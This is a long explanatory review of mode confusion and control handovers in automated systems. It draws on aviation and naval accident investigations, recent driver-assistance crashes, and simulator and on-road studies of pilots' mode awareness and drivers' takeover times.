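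In Miami, a light push on the control column accidentally released the Eastern autopilot's altitude hold, while in Nagoya a hard push failed to disconnect the China Airlines autopilot when the pilot needed control. Airbus had already offered a modification that would disconnect the autopilot after a strong push in go-around mode, but China Airlines had not yet installed it on the accident aircraft. Lowering the force required makes it easier for a pilot to regain control but also makes accidental releases more likely. The best force depends partly on how clearly the aircraft alerts the crew to the release.

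Asiana 214 struck a seawall short of the runway at San Francisco on 6 July 2013, and three of the 307 people on board died. According to the NTSB's 2014 report, the pilot was new to the Boeing 777 and too high on the approach. He selected a mode for changing altitude, and the aircraft began to climb because the crew had already set a higher altitude in case they had to abandon the landing. He switched off the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle, which put the autothrottle, the system that controls engine power, into a mode called HOLD.

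In HOLD mode, the autothrottle leaves the thrust levers where they are. The pilot believed it would still maintain speed, as it did in most other modes. The speed fell from the intended 137 knots to about 103 before the crew made a late attempt to climb away. The NTSB put the crew's handling of the approach, including the unintended loss of automatic speed control, first among the causes. It also listed the complexity of the automation and shortcomings in how Boeing and Asiana had explained it.

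A clearer display would probably have helped most at Strasbourg, where a decimal point and a small label distinguished a normal descent from a dangerous one. At San Francisco, the cockpit display correctly showed "HOLD", but a pilot who read it would still have needed to know that HOLD does not protect the aircraft's speed. The remedy there was training or changing how the mode works.

### Confusion over which station has control

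Before dawn on 21 August 2017, the US Navy destroyer John S. McCain turned into the path of the tanker Alnic MC near Singapore. The collision killed ten sailors. The destroyer's crew had moved control of the steering to another console without realising it. They spent the last three minutes before the collision responding to what they thought was a steering failure, although the steering worked throughout.

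Sailors could steer the USS John S McCain from five stations, including the helm, the lee helm directly beside it, and aft steering, an auxiliary station for emergencies, according to *Collision Between Alnic MC and the USS John S McCain* (2018), the official investigation by Singapore's Transport Safety Investigation Bureau. The steering mode determined how many permissions a transfer needed. In backup manual mode, any station could take the steering without permission from the station that had it.

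The captain had ordered backup manual at 4:36 that morning. According to gCaptain, a maritime news site, he distrusted the computerised steering system, which the Navy had installed a year earlier, because it constantly indicated problems that were mostly false alarms. He therefore preferred a simpler fallback, as an engineer might with an unreliable AI controller. But the NTSB found in *Insufficient Training, Inadequate Bridge Operating Procedures, Lack of Operational Oversight* that this fallback lacked a safeguard against accidental transfers.

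The US Navy's *USS Fitzgerald and USS John S McCain Collision Reports* give the times of the main events:

| Time | Event | Station with steering |
|---|---|---|
| 5:19 | Captain orders the lee helm to take over the throttles | Helm |
| 5:20:39 | Steering moves to the lee helm and the rudder centres | Lee helm |
| 5:21 | Helmsman reports a loss of steering | Lee helm |
| 5:22:07 | Lee helmsman slows only the left propeller | Lee helm |
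| 5:23:01 | Aft steering takes control | Aft steering |
| 5:23:16 | Helm takes control back | Helm |
| 5:23:24 | Lee helmsman matches the throttles | Helm |
| 5:23:27 | Aft steering takes control again | Aft steering |
| 5:23:58 | Tanker hits the destroyer | Aft steering |

The captain gave the first order because the helmsman was struggling to steer and control the speed at the same time. The captain wanted to transfer only throttle control, and it remains unclear who transferred the steering as well. According to Soule's summary of the NTSB's analysis, the lee helmsman and a supervisor both said they had been trying to transfer thrust.

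The helmsman had been holding the rudder 1 to 4 degrees to the right to stay on course in a current. When steering passed to the lee helm, the rudder moved to the centre and the ship began to turn left. A bumpless transfer would have kept the rudder where it was, giving the crew more time to notice the change.

The helmsman thought the wheel had stopped working. The crew responded as they would to a real steering failure, by switching to other steering units and sending sailors to aft steering. Switching units could not help because the original ones were working, and nobody on the bridge checked whether another station had control.

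The transfer had also uncoupled the throttles, and the crew did not notice this mode change. The throttles were normally "ganged", so that moving one changed the speed of both propellers. When the captain ordered the ship to slow down, the lee helmsman reduced one throttle, but the other propeller kept running at its old speed for more than a minute, which turned the ship further left. This was a mode error, because the same action would have slowed both propellers if the throttles had still been coupled.

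The Navy counted five transfers of steering, three of them within 26 seconds in the final minute before the collision. When aft steering took control for the last time, its rudder setting was still 33 degrees left from a steering test. The sailors there applied right rudder and nearly stopped the turn, but the tanker hit the ship 14 seconds later.

These last transfers resemble chattering, except that people did the switching instead of a monitor. The Transport Safety Investigation Bureau said the transfers probably added to the confusion about which station had control. Requiring the current station to approve each transfer would have blocked the accidental one at 5:20:39. This requirement need not have delayed a real emergency takeover, because aft steering had an override button that let it take control without approval.

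### A warning that switched on and off

Air France 447 crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009 while flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, killing all 228 people on board. In its 2012 final report, France's accident investigation agency, the BEA, found that ice crystals had blocked the probes that measure the Airbus A330's airspeed, making the readings unreliable for about a minute. The autopilot disconnected, and the pilots had to fly by hand, at night and at high altitude.

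At the same moment, the flight-control computers changed from "normal law" to "alternate law". Normal law prevents a pilot from stalling the aircraft, even with the stick pulled fully back. Alternate law lacks this protection, although the nose responds to the stick in much the same way. One of the pilots read out the message about the change, but the pilot flying had already raised the nose. The aircraft climbed to nearly 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled.

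The computers stayed in alternate law for the rest of the flight, even after the airspeed readings recovered, but the information the pilots received kept switching.

The stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds and then stopped, although the aircraft was still stalled. The warning depends on the angle at which air meets the wings, and the computers treated readings of this angle as invalid whenever the measured airspeed was below 60 knots. The stall had become so severe that the measured speed fell below this limit. When the pilot later correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning started again. Raising the nose could silence it, so a pilot who trusted the warning would have had a reason to do the opposite of what was needed.

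The flight directors, the bars on the display that guide a pilot's steering, also disappeared and reappeared several times, in different modes. At times they indicated that the nose should go up. The BEA thought this might have influenced the pilot, though it could not establish whether he was following them. The autopilot disconnected more than four minutes before the impact, but the crew never identified the stall.

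Hysteresis around the 60-knot limit could have made the warning switch on and off less often, but a warning that stops during a deep stall is misleading even if it stops only once. The underlying mistake was to treat missing data as evidence that there was no danger. The warning could instead stay on until a valid reading shows that the stall is over. A monitor for an AI controller can have the same problem. If its sensor fails while the fallback is active, the missing reading should not count as permission to switch back to the AI.

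### Crashes of cars with driver assistance

The evidence from recent car crashes is much thinner. On 29 March 2025, a Xiaomi SU7 hit a concrete barrier on a Chinese expressway, killing three people, and the most detailed public timeline came from the manufacturer. The car was travelling at 116 km/h with its assistance system on as it approached a lane closed for roadworks. According to Xiaomi, the system detected an obstacle, issued a warning and began to slow the car. The driver took over about a second later, steering and braking. The car crashed two to four seconds after the warning, and its last recorded speed was about 97 km/h.

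With a reaction time of one second and hard braking at 8 metres per second squared, a car needs about 97 metres to stop from 116 km/h. The SU7 covered about 60 to 120 metres in the two to four seconds before the crash, so even a driver who reacted well might have hit the barrier. This timeline is consistent with the driver having known which mode the car was in. The forward switch, with a person as the fallback, may have come after the car had left the recoverable region.

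In another fatal crash, US investigators have established that the driver overrode the car's automated system, but not necessarily why. Campbell (2026) reported the finding in July in *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash*. The road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), is also investigating. The driver may have meant to take over, pressed a pedal by mistake or misunderstood what the system was doing, and only a misunderstanding of the system would be mode confusion.

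Popa (2026), in *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*, reports that two Tesla drivers died in October 2025 after their cars stopped in live freeway lanes. On 6 October, a Model 3 was stationary in the centre lane of Interstate 4 in Florida at about 9:25 pm when a truck clipped it and pushed it into a second truck. On 31 October, a pickup hit the back of another stationary Model 3 on a freeway in Mesa, Arizona, just after 3 am.

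Lambert (2026) reported in *Tesla driver who died when his car stopped on highway* that Florida troopers could not explain why the first car had stopped. Lambert matched both crashes to reports that Tesla had filed with NHTSA. In each report, Tesla recorded the driver-assistance system as "Verified Engaged" and the car's speed before the crash as 0 mph. Tesla redacted the crash narrative, the software version and whether the car was within the system's operating area.

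The redactions remove the most important information, the reason the cars stopped. They may have stopped because the drivers did not respond to warnings, because the software detected an obstacle that wasn't there, or for some other reason. If a car stopped because its driver was unresponsive, the fallback worked as designed but still left the driver in danger, and rules on stopping in lane have to address that risk.

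"Engaged" also has a broad meaning in these filings. Lambert (2026), in *A second Tesla driver died stopped on a freeway with Autopilot/Self-Driving on*, explains that manufacturers must report a crash if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. The public record therefore does not establish that the system was on at impact, or that it stopped the car. According to Lambert, Tesla holds more data on the Mesa crash, including the event-data recorder, so investigators may be able to find out.

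Lambert later described two more fatal crashes in New Jersey with driver assistance engaged, in *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man* (2026) and *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (2026). These cases, too, give evidence of which system was on but not of what the drivers believed.

### Frequency and hindsight

A good investigation can reveal a failure that nobody thought to test for. On the Royal Majesty, the position alarm and the receiver's fallback both worked, but the fallback made the alarm useless. Engineers who tested each device separately would have been unlikely to find this. One well-documented case is enough to prove that such a failure can happen.

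Investigators cannot calculate from accident files how often people misunderstand a mode, because confusion that ends harmlessly leaves no file. The files also omit the crashes that fallbacks prevented. If a fallback prevented twenty crashes for every one it contributed to, only the crash it contributed to would be on file. The BEA partly filled this gap by examining earlier flights in which similar Airbus aircraft had lost their airspeed readings at cruising altitude. Those crews had kept control, so the loss of the readings and the change of control law did not by themselves make a crash inevitable.

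After almost any accident involving automation, investigators can say in hindsight that the operators would have acted differently if they had known the system's true state. They can therefore cite "mode confusion" even when it explains little, which can lead them to overlook fatigue, poor training or bad management.

The explanation of the Eastern crash changed in a later retelling. The NTSB's probable cause, quoted in This Day in Aviation's *29 December 1972*, was that the crew failed to monitor the instruments and notice the descent because the landing-gear problem had distracted them. The FAA's later summary, *Lockheed Model L-1011*, attributes the crash to "an inadvertent autopilot disconnection" that the crew did not notice. This account emphasizes the mode change and describes it inaccurately, because only altitude hold was released and the autopilot remained on.

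Investigators of the same accident can rank its causes differently. For the John S. McCain, Singapore's investigators emphasised the missteps during the transfer and the confusion over which station had control. The US Navy listed a loss of situational awareness, failure to follow navigation rules and insufficient knowledge of the controls. In *Collision between US Navy Destroyer John S McCain and Tanker Alnic MC*, the NTSB named the Navy's lack of effective oversight as the probable cause, and backup manual mode only as a contributing factor. These accounts are compatible, because poor training makes mode confusion more likely and a permissive mode makes its consequences worse. But a count of accidents "caused by mode confusion" would depend on which report was used.

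One way to guard against hindsight is to check whether people did something at the time that makes sense only if they held the wrong belief. On the McCain, the helmsman reported a loss of steering and the crew carried out the procedure for one while the steering was working, which is strong evidence that they held the wrong belief. The evidence for Air Inter is weaker because investigators had to infer the crew's belief largely from the descent rate that the belief would explain. There is no public evidence of what the drivers of the two stationary Teslas believed.

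Designers can sometimes fix a hazard before the cause of an accident is certain. After the Strasbourg crash, Airbus changed the A320's display to show vertical speed with four digits, so that "−33" became "−3300". This made it much harder to confuse the vertical speed and flight path angle settings, and the change was worth making even if something else had caused the crash.

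## Experiments on whether people know the active mode

Researchers can change a mode on purpose in an experiment and ask people which mode they believe is active, instead of inferring this from an accident. They first studied airline pilots, whose aircraft had many automatic modes long before cars did.

### Pilots and planted events

In *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, Sarter and Woods (1993) tested 20 pilots one at a time on a Boeing 737-300 training simulator. Each pilot flew from Los Angeles to San Francisco, which took about an hour, while an instructor played both the second pilot and the air traffic controller. Fourteen of the pilots averaged about 1,000 hours' experience of highly automated airliners, and the other six were just finishing their training on the 737-300. The researchers planted events to expose gaps in the pilots' knowledge and asked them questions at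 quiet moments.

One question was how to abandon a takeoff at 40 knots. Below 64 knots, the autothrottle pushes the thrust levers towards takeoff power, so a pilot who pulls them back must also disconnect the autothrottle to stop them advancing again. Sixteen of the 20 pilots left out this step, and only three of those 16 remembered it when prompted. Only five pilots could name both of the main mode indications that appear during the takeoff run.

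Pilots also had trouble getting out of a mode. Seven knew no way to leave the automatic approach mode once it had locked on to the runway's guidance signals. Another seven named at least one method that works and at least one that doesn't. If a controller ordered an immediate turn to avoid another aircraft, these pilots might waste time on a method that has no effect. The crew at Nagoya had a similar problem with go-around mode.

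During the approach, the researchers cut off the signal that guides the aircraft down to the runway. The main display showed this only by removing an indicator and the guidance bars. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, although they were looking directly at the display. The MD-88's blank window was a similarly weak cue.

Experience helped with some errors much more than others. Five of the six trainees entered a new target, such as an altitude, and then forgot to activate the mode that would fly to it. They did this nine times, whereas only two of the 14 experienced pilots did it, once each. Pilots can notice this error in ordinary flying because the aircraft doesn't go where they intended. The two groups differed greatly on only three of the set tasks, and the abandoned takeoff was not one of them. Pilots rarely abandon a takeoff at 40 knots, so they can hold a wrong belief about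 the autothrottle for years.

Most of these results concern what pilots knew about how modes work, not whether they knew which mode was active. In a later study, published in 2000, the same researchers used a full simulator of the Airbus A320, a more automated aircraft. They again found mode errors and automation surprises, and concluded that the aircraft's greater independence gave pilots more opportunities to intervene late or not at all.

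### Where pilots look

*What's it doing now?* (Mumaw, 2000) describes an experiment that tested whether pilots notice changes in the mode display. Boeing ran it with NASA and with Sarter and the psychologist Christopher Wickens at the University of Illinois. Ten captains and ten first officers, who all flew only the Boeing 747-400, each made a one-hour simulated flight with an experimenter as the second pilot, while equipment recorded where they looked. During each flight, the researchers made three artificial changes to the mode display, two to the mode for climbing and descending and one to the autothrottle mode.

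In results published in 2007, the team found that pilots looked at basic flight information, such as speed and altitude, far more than at the mode display. They often failed to check that a mode they had selected was active, and often missed automatic changes. Sometimes they looked at the new mode without working out what it meant for the flight. According to Rosenkrans (2008), Boeing research found that pilots miss 30 to 40% of changes on the mode display, even though a green box draws attention to them.

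Pilots have good reason to look mostly at speed and altitude, because these can become dangerous within seconds and a mistake about the mode will usually affect them eventually. Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, report from several studies that crews mostly discover such mistakes from the aircraft's behaviour rather than from the display. For example, they notice that the aircraft has flown past the point where it should have begun to descend. By then, they may have little time to correct the mistake.

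Eye-tracking alone cannot show what a pilot knew. *Limitations on the use of eye-tracking data to understand operator awareness* warns that people can look at an indication without becoming aware of it, and can be aware of information they did not look at, such as a mode change that a colleague told them about. The paper recommends adding other evidence, such as the pilot's own account and use of the controls.

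### Cars with two levels of automation

Mode awareness matters more in a car that offers both partial and conditional automation, because the driver's duties change with the mode. Kim, Novakazi and Karlsson (2025), in *Is conditionally automated driving a bad idea?*, cite an experiment by Feldhütter, Segler and Bengler in which drivers who alternated between the two levels made more mode errors than drivers who had only partial automation.

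Kim and colleagues ran a study on a public highway in Gothenburg in 2022. Sixteen drivers spent about 45 minutes in a modified Volvo with manual, level 2 and level 3 driving modes. A person hidden in the back seat drove the car in level 3, a setup researchers call a "Wizard of Oz" design. The drivers spoke their thoughts aloud, cameras recorded their hands, and the researchers interviewed them afterwards. Each driver used two versions of the instrument display, one in each direction of travel.

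| What drivers did | Times observed | Number of drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Switched off level 2 by accident | 6 | 3 |
| Tried to start level 3 when it was unavailable | 19 | 4 or 15 |
| Took their hands off the wheel in level 2 | 11 | 5 |
| Kept their hands on the wheel in level 3 | 12 | 3 |
| Were unsure of the mode after a takeover request | 3 | 3 |

For the second row, Kim and colleagues report four drivers in their text but 15 in their table. The 19 attempts could therefore mean that a few drivers kept repeating a mistake or that nearly everyone made it about once.

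The confusion after takeover requests occurred only at a driver's first request, although each driver had about eight. Two of the three drivers expressed surprise that the car had gone to manual driving instead of back to level 2, which they had been using before level 3. Drive Pilot also went to manual driving for the SlashGear tester. One experience was apparently enough to correct the drivers' expectation.

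The accidental switch-offs were more persistent. Drivers caused them by touching the brake or pressing the accelerator for too long. They eventually saw that level 2 was off, but the display did not show why, and the same drivers accidentally switched it off again. Practice can help only if people can tell which of their actions caused the change. The study's 45 minutes is too short to show the effects of months of daily use, and the researchers in the car may have made drivers more careful. For safety, the drivers had to leave level 3 by pressing two buttons, so the study could not test what happens when somebody grabs the wheel.

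### Comparing pilots with drivers

Drivers, like pilots, tend to discover a mode change from the vehicle's motion. Kim and colleagues describe an on-road study by Wilson and others in which drivers realised that level 2 was off when the car did not slow down as they had expected it to. For both drivers and pilots, experience seems to remove errors with quick and obvious consequences, but it does less to correct misunderstandings that everyday use rarely exposes.

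The pilots' and drivers' error rates are not directly comparable. The experienced 737 pilots had around 1,000 hours with automated cockpits, and the researchers deliberately gave them rare and difficult situations. The Gothenburg drivers had a short introduction, like one from a car dealer, and then about 8 minutes of level 3 in each direction on an ordinary road. A higher error rate among the pilots would therefore not mean that they understood their aircraft less well than the drivers understood their cars.

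Airliners also have a second pilot who can check the mode, whereas a driver usually has nobody else to do so. In both Boeing simulator studies, an instructor or experimenter sat in the second seat, so the results do not show how often a real colleague would have caught the mistake. Jarvis (2017), in *Concurrent Pilot Instrument Monitoring in the Automated Multi-Crew Airline Cockpit*, points out that most research has tested individuals flying the aircraft, and very little has tested crews or the pilot who monitors.

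If each of two pilots independently missed 35% of mode changes, both would miss the same change only about 12% of the time. The actual rate is probably higher, because the pilots have similar training and may be distracted by the same thing, as the whole Eastern crew was by the landing-gear light. Airlines may be able to lower it by training the monitoring pilot, which was the aim of *A Training Study to Improve Monitoring During A Go-Around*, but car makers don't have that option.

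### When a wrong action isn't confusion

As in the German study of Drive Pilot, the Gothenburg drivers' behaviour does not show why they let go of the wheel in level 2. Kim and colleagues suggest that the drivers in the 11 cases may have thought they were in level 3, misunderstood the instructions, or been testing what the car could do. In two cases, their hands hovered beside the wheel, which looks more like a test. Drivers may also have known the mode but carried over a habit from level 3. Conversely, a driver who holds the wheel in level 3 may be confused about the mode or not trust the car.

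In *Raising Awareness for Confusion*, Plum and Shi (2025) argue that research on driving modes too often treats a wrong action as proof of confusion. Workload, distraction, a slip or deliberate risk-taking can also cause a wrong action. Nor does a correct action prove that the driver knows the active mode, because a confused driver may act correctly by chance or because the display prompts it.

Suppose that 10 out of 100 drivers in level 2 believe they are in level 3, and eight of them let go of the wheel. Nine of the other 90 let go deliberately. A researcher who treats letting go as confusion will count 17 confused drivers, but only eight of those are confused, and the count misses the two confused drivers who kept hold. If a new display persuaded the nine who let go deliberately to hold the wheel, the count would fall from 17 to eight, even though the display hadn't corrected anyone's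 belief about the mode.

Plum and Shi recommend combining several measures to rule out other explanations. In this example, asking the 17 drivers which mode was active would separate the eight from the nine. Asking everyone would also find the other two. The question can prompt a driver to check the display, so it works best in a simulator, where researchers can freeze the scene and blank the screens first. On the road, researchers have to rely more on drivers' comments and video. One Gothenburg driver who held the wheel in level 3 described trying to work out the difference between the two systems, which makes confusion more likely than distrust in that case.

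Kurpiers and colleagues, cited by Plum and Shi, distinguish knowing what each mode does from knowing which mode is active. The questions to 737 pilots about abandoned takeoffs mainly tested the first, and the artificial changes on the 747's display mainly tested the second. Plum and Shi know of no standard test for mode awareness in driving, which makes it hard to compare results from different experiments.

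### Getting people to notice a change

Designers have tried many ways of showing the mode. Dönmez Özkan, Mirnig and colleagues (2021), in *Mode Awareness Interfaces in Automated Vehicles, Robotics, and Aviation*, reviewed 103 papers and found that text and icons were the most common. Others included sounds, lights, vibration in the steering wheel or seat, small tilting movements of the car, and scents. Most of the experiments took place in simulators or laboratories. They found only one long-term study in everyday use, which followed Tesla drivers for six months.

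Sarter's *Multimodal Communication In Support of Coordinative Functions in Human-Machine Teams* summarises the two experiments that compare cues most clearly. Instructor pilots flew a desktop simulator while the automation sometimes changed mode without a command. Some pilots had only the standard text display. Others had a more conspicuous text display, a strip of coloured light along the bottom of the screens, or small vibrating devices on the wrist.

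| Cue | People tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Standard text display | Instructor pilots | Lowest detection of mode changes |
| Coloured light or more conspicuous display | Instructor pilots | Better detection, but pilots still missed many changes |
| Vibration on the wrist | Instructor pilots | Nearly perfect detection, even when pilots were busy |
| Sound added to a visual display | Drivers on the road | Drivers still missed an accidental switch-off |
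| Large picture of hands on the wheel | 16 drivers on the road | 4 cases of letting go in level 2, against 7 with a small icon |

The vibration did not make pilots worse at their other tasks, such as following the flight path or spotting traffic. Light cues can be hard to see against their surroundings. In a follow-up experiment, pilots noticed fewer of them against a moving background with similar colours, which is typical of modern cockpits.

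These pilots expected mode changes because they had instructions to report them. The vibration might work less well on a pilot who has felt no vibration for three hours, though the text display would probably do worse too. The results also may not carry over to a steering wheel or car seat, because the road makes both vibrate and a level 3 driver may not be touching the wheel.

A cue has to show what has changed as well as attract attention. In Sarter's experiments, pilots identified the kind of change from the colour of a light in all but one of 576 cases. When vibration on the inside or outside of the wrist signalled the kind of change, they misinterpreted it in seven of 168 cases. But the pilots only had to tell two kinds of change apart, and an autopilot has many more modes.

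Speech can name any mode, but a spoken message doesn't last. It also competes with other sounds, such as the radio that pilots listen to for much of a flight. Sarter cites an experiment by Latorella in which people took longer to acknowledge an interruption during a listening task than during a visual one. A vibration or spoken message therefore needs a lasting display as well, so that a person who missed or forgot the cue can still check the mode.

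The evidence on icons is weaker. The large picture of hands on the wheel may have made drivers less likely to let go, but only five drivers let go, and Kim and colleagues did not design the study to compare the two displays. They cite a separate experiment in which a permanent icon or text helped drivers understand that level 2 required their hands on the wheel.

### Showing what the car sees and plans

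A driver may know that level 2 is on and still not realise that it has failed to detect a pedestrian. The car gives no warning of such a silent failure, and a display that announces mode changes doesn't reveal it because the mode hasn't changed.

Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Awareness to Intent*, tested whether drivers cope better if they can see what the system has detected and what it intends to do. The 48 drivers, aged 23 to 42, sat in a moving simulator with a display that appeared to lie over the road ahead. The researchers divided them equally among four versions:

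| Display | What drivers saw | How a silent failure could appear |
|---|---|---|
| None | Only the road | No sign |
| Perception | Coloured boxes around detected objects | The hazard had no box |
| Plan | A green line showing the next 3 to 5 seconds | The line ran into the hazard |
| Both | Boxes and line | Either sign or both |

Half of each group drove by day and half at night. Every driver experienced six silent failures. In three, the hazard, such as a construction zone, was visible from the start. In the other three, the hazard was hidden at first, such as a pedestrian who stepped out from behind a parked car. The drivers took over successfully in 186 of the 218 analyzed events.

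After each event, the drivers rated their awareness of the situation on a seven-point scale. Ratings were 0.61 points higher with the perception display than with none, and 0.45 points higher than with both displays together. Wang and colleagues suggest that the combined display gave drivers too much to look at. The plan display had a clearer effect on trust, raising it by about 16 points, while the combined display raised it by about 21. The average trust rating across the study was 46.

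None of the three displays had a significant direct effect on whether drivers took over successfully. The researchers therefore used a path analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step. All three displays were associated with higher awareness, which was in turn associated with more successful takeovers. The researchers conclude that the displays help indirectly.

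This conclusion is plausible but uncertain. Drivers rated their awareness after they had avoided the hazard or failed to, and avoiding a pedestrian may itself make a driver feel more aware. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that knowing the outcome can influence such ratings. The lack of a direct effect is also not strong evidence that the displays are useless, because the researchers calculated that, with 12 drivers per display, they had only a 43% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect.

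Darkness affected takeovers much more than the displays did. After allowing for the other factors, the odds of a successful takeover at night were about one fifteenth of those by day, and drivers who took over had about 0.6 seconds less to spare. The paper's results show slightly lower awareness ratings at night than by day, but its discussion describes them as higher and attributes this to extra vigilance.

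The rise in trust could be harmful in a level 2 car, because a driver who trusts the system more may watch the road less. The experiment was not a good test of this, because the drivers had practised one silent failure beforehand and then met six more in a single drive. On a real road, the green line might be right for months before it was first shown passing through a pedestrian.

The perception display has a different weakness. When the car fails to detect a pedestrian, the display shows no box, much as the 737's display removed an indicator when the guidance signal was lost. A driver can notice the missing box only by seeing the pedestrian without the display's help. The display may still help if checking the boxes keeps the driver looking at the road, but a driver who treats the boxes as a complete list of hazards will overlook the ones the car didn't detect.

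## Experiments on drivers taking back control

Even a driver who knows that the car is handing over control may be holding a phone and unaware of the traffic when they have to take over. In a typical experiment, people sit in a simulated level 3 car, read or play a game while it drives, and then get a takeover request. Researchers most often report the takeover time, which is the time from the request to the driver's first effective control action.

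### The steps of a takeover

A takeover has several steps, and each common measure captures only part of it.

| Step | What researchers measure |
|---|---|
| Notice the request | Time until the eyes leave the other task |
| Look up | Time until the first look at the road |
| Move hands and feet to the controls | Time until the hands touch the wheel |
| Understand the scene | Mirror and shoulder checks, or questions about the traffic |
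| Act | Takeover time |
| Steady the car | Drifting within the lane, steering corrections, harsh acceleration |

The steps can overlap, and a driver may brake before understanding much.

Researchers stop timing a takeover at different points. In *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a review of 100 articles, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026) report that some stop at the first physical sign that the driver is returning to the controls, such as a hand on the wheel. Others wait for the first deliberate input, usually a steering angle of more than 2 degrees or a brake pedal pressed more than 10% of the way. In *Highly automated driving*, a 2025 simulator study, drivers could regain control by pressing a pedal, turning the wheel or pushing a button. A driver can push a button before looking at the road, so a short takeover time in that study is weaker evidence that the driver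 is ready to drive than it would be in a study that requires steering or braking.

### What makes drivers slower

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) contains the largest collection of takeover times, with 520 averages from 129 studies and 4,556 participants. The overall average was 2.72 seconds, but the averages for individual groups ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

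Much of this range comes from differences in what the researchers asked people to do. In one experiment, people had to brake when a red stop sign appeared, and took 0.87 seconds on average. In the experiment with the longest average, the car counted down from 60 seconds, and people had little reason to hurry.

To separate the causes, Zhang and colleagues compared pairs of conditions within the same experiment:

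| Change in conditions | Effect on average takeover time (s) |
|---|---|
| More time available before the hazard or system limit | +1.35 |
| Driver holding a device | +1.33 |
| Eyes closed beforehand, instead of alert with no task | +1.19 |
| Other traffic nearby | +0.49 |
| Hands-free visual task, instead of no task | +0.29 |
| Driver able to anticipate the request | −0.54 |
| Request given, instead of none | −0.58 |
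| Second takeover, instead of first | −1.00 |
| Sound or vibration, instead of a purely visual request | −1.41 |

The figures for closed eyes, traffic, anticipation, and sound or vibration each come from five or fewer studies. The effect of holding a device is better supported, because Zhang and colleagues also found it when they compared results across studies. Moving the arms back to the wheel can take longer than noticing and understanding the request. The researchers therefore recommend that cars that may issue urgent requests show films or messages on a mounted screen, and that drivers not hold devices.

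Age had no consistent effect in the experiments, even though some compared people around 20 with people around 70. Older people generally react more slowly in laboratory tests, but they may compensate by driving more cautiously or becoming less absorbed in the non-driving task.

### Why a fast response may be a bad one

Drivers generally take longer to take back control when they have more time. Zhang and colleagues cite an earlier review in which the average takeover time was 1.14 seconds when drivers had 3 seconds' warning and 3.04 seconds when they had 7, about two fifths of the available time in both cases. Takeover time therefore depends on motivation as well as ability, and a short takeover time may only mean that the situation was frightening.

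*Take over! How long does it take to get the driver back into the loop?* (Gold, Damböck and colleagues, 2013) examined what drivers do with extra time. Thirty-two BMW employees worked on a visual search task in a moving simulator while the car drove itself at 120 km/h. The researchers had told them that the system was flawless and needed no monitoring. After about 14 minutes, the car in front suddenly changed lanes and revealed an accident, which was 5 seconds away for half the drivers and 7 for the rest. At the same moment, a tone and an icon signalled them to take over.

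After excluding four people who had noticed the accident too early, the researchers had 15 drivers with 5 seconds and 13 with 7:

| Warning | First braking (s) | First steering (s) | Strongest acceleration, average (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 2.06 | 2.27 | 6.8 |
| 7 seconds | 3.10 | 3.65 | 5.7 |

The drivers given 5 seconds acted sooner, but three of them stopped completely without needing to or swerved onto the hard shoulder. The drivers given 7 seconds used half to two thirds of the extra time before acting and the rest on the manoeuvre. In both groups, only a minority looked over their shoulder before changing lanes. The researchers had left the next lane empty, but on a real road some of these successful takeovers could have ended in collisions with a car in the blind spot.

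People often prefer 7 seconds to 5 because of this experiment, but the difference in acceleration between the two groups was not statistically significant. The contrast with thirteen other people, who drove the same route by hand without a warning, is much clearer. Their strongest accelerations averaged 2.9 m/s² when the accident was 5 seconds away and 1.8 m/s² when it was 7. Drivers coming out of automation reacted more harshly with 7 seconds than manual drivers did with 5, so two extra seconds did not make up for not having followed the traffic.

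Liang and colleagues conclude that results improve as the warning becomes longer than the driver's takeover time, but worsen again if it is unnecessarily long. A driver who is warned too early may look up, see an empty road, take the request for a false alarm and go back to reading.

### The slow drivers behind the average

Takeover times vary much more when there is no emergency. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton asked 26 people to resume control in a simulator, once after reading a newspaper and once after monitoring the system. The car was travelling at 70 mph in a non-urgent situation, much like approaching a motorway exit. Eureka's *Takeover time in driverless cars crucial to safety* gives the range as 1.9 to 25.7 seconds. Drivers took longer after reading.

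*Rolling out the red (and green) carpet*, by Eriksson, Petermeijer and colleagues, reports that drivers take a median of 2.1 to 3.5 seconds longer to take back control when there is no time pressure, depending on how absorbed they are in another task. The driver who took 25.7 seconds may have been finishing a paragraph, and might have reacted much faster to an alarm. But a car that asks the driver to take over for a motorway exit has to leave enough time for people who finish what they are doing first.

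The University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017) reports the researchers' advice to design for the whole range of drivers instead of the average one. At 130 km/h, a car travels 98 metres during the average takeover time of 2.72 seconds, but 928 metres during one of 25.7 seconds.

Suppose a car at this speed issues a takeover request 7 seconds before it would reach a stationary obstacle, which is then 253 metres away. Braking hard, at 8 metres per second squared, the car needs 82 metres to stop. The average driver begins braking with 155 metres left and stops easily. A driver who takes 5 seconds has 72 metres left and hits the obstacle at about 44 km/h. To avoid a collision, a driver must begin braking within 4.7 seconds, which is only two seconds slower than average.

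Gold and colleagues' results allow a rough estimate of how many drivers might miss this limit. Drivers given 7 seconds to take over first braked after 3.10 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 0.66 seconds. If braking times follow a log-normal curve, which has a long tail of slow responses, about one driver in 60 would take longer than 4.7 seconds. An experiment with 13 drivers would probably not include anyone that slow. The calculation is only illustrative, since so small a group can't establish the shape of the tail.

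Zhang and colleagues point out that studies leave drivers who never respond out of the average takeover time, which makes it too low. *Great need for research into human takeover from automated driving*, by the German vehicle-testing company DEKRA, reports that people had their hands on the wheel after 5.1 seconds on average, but four made no attempt to take over. An average is also a poor guide to how long a driver who has fallen asleep would take. Zhang and colleagues suggest that accidents may come from takeover times beyond the 99.999th percentile. If a fleet issued a million takeover requests a day, ten would fall in that group.

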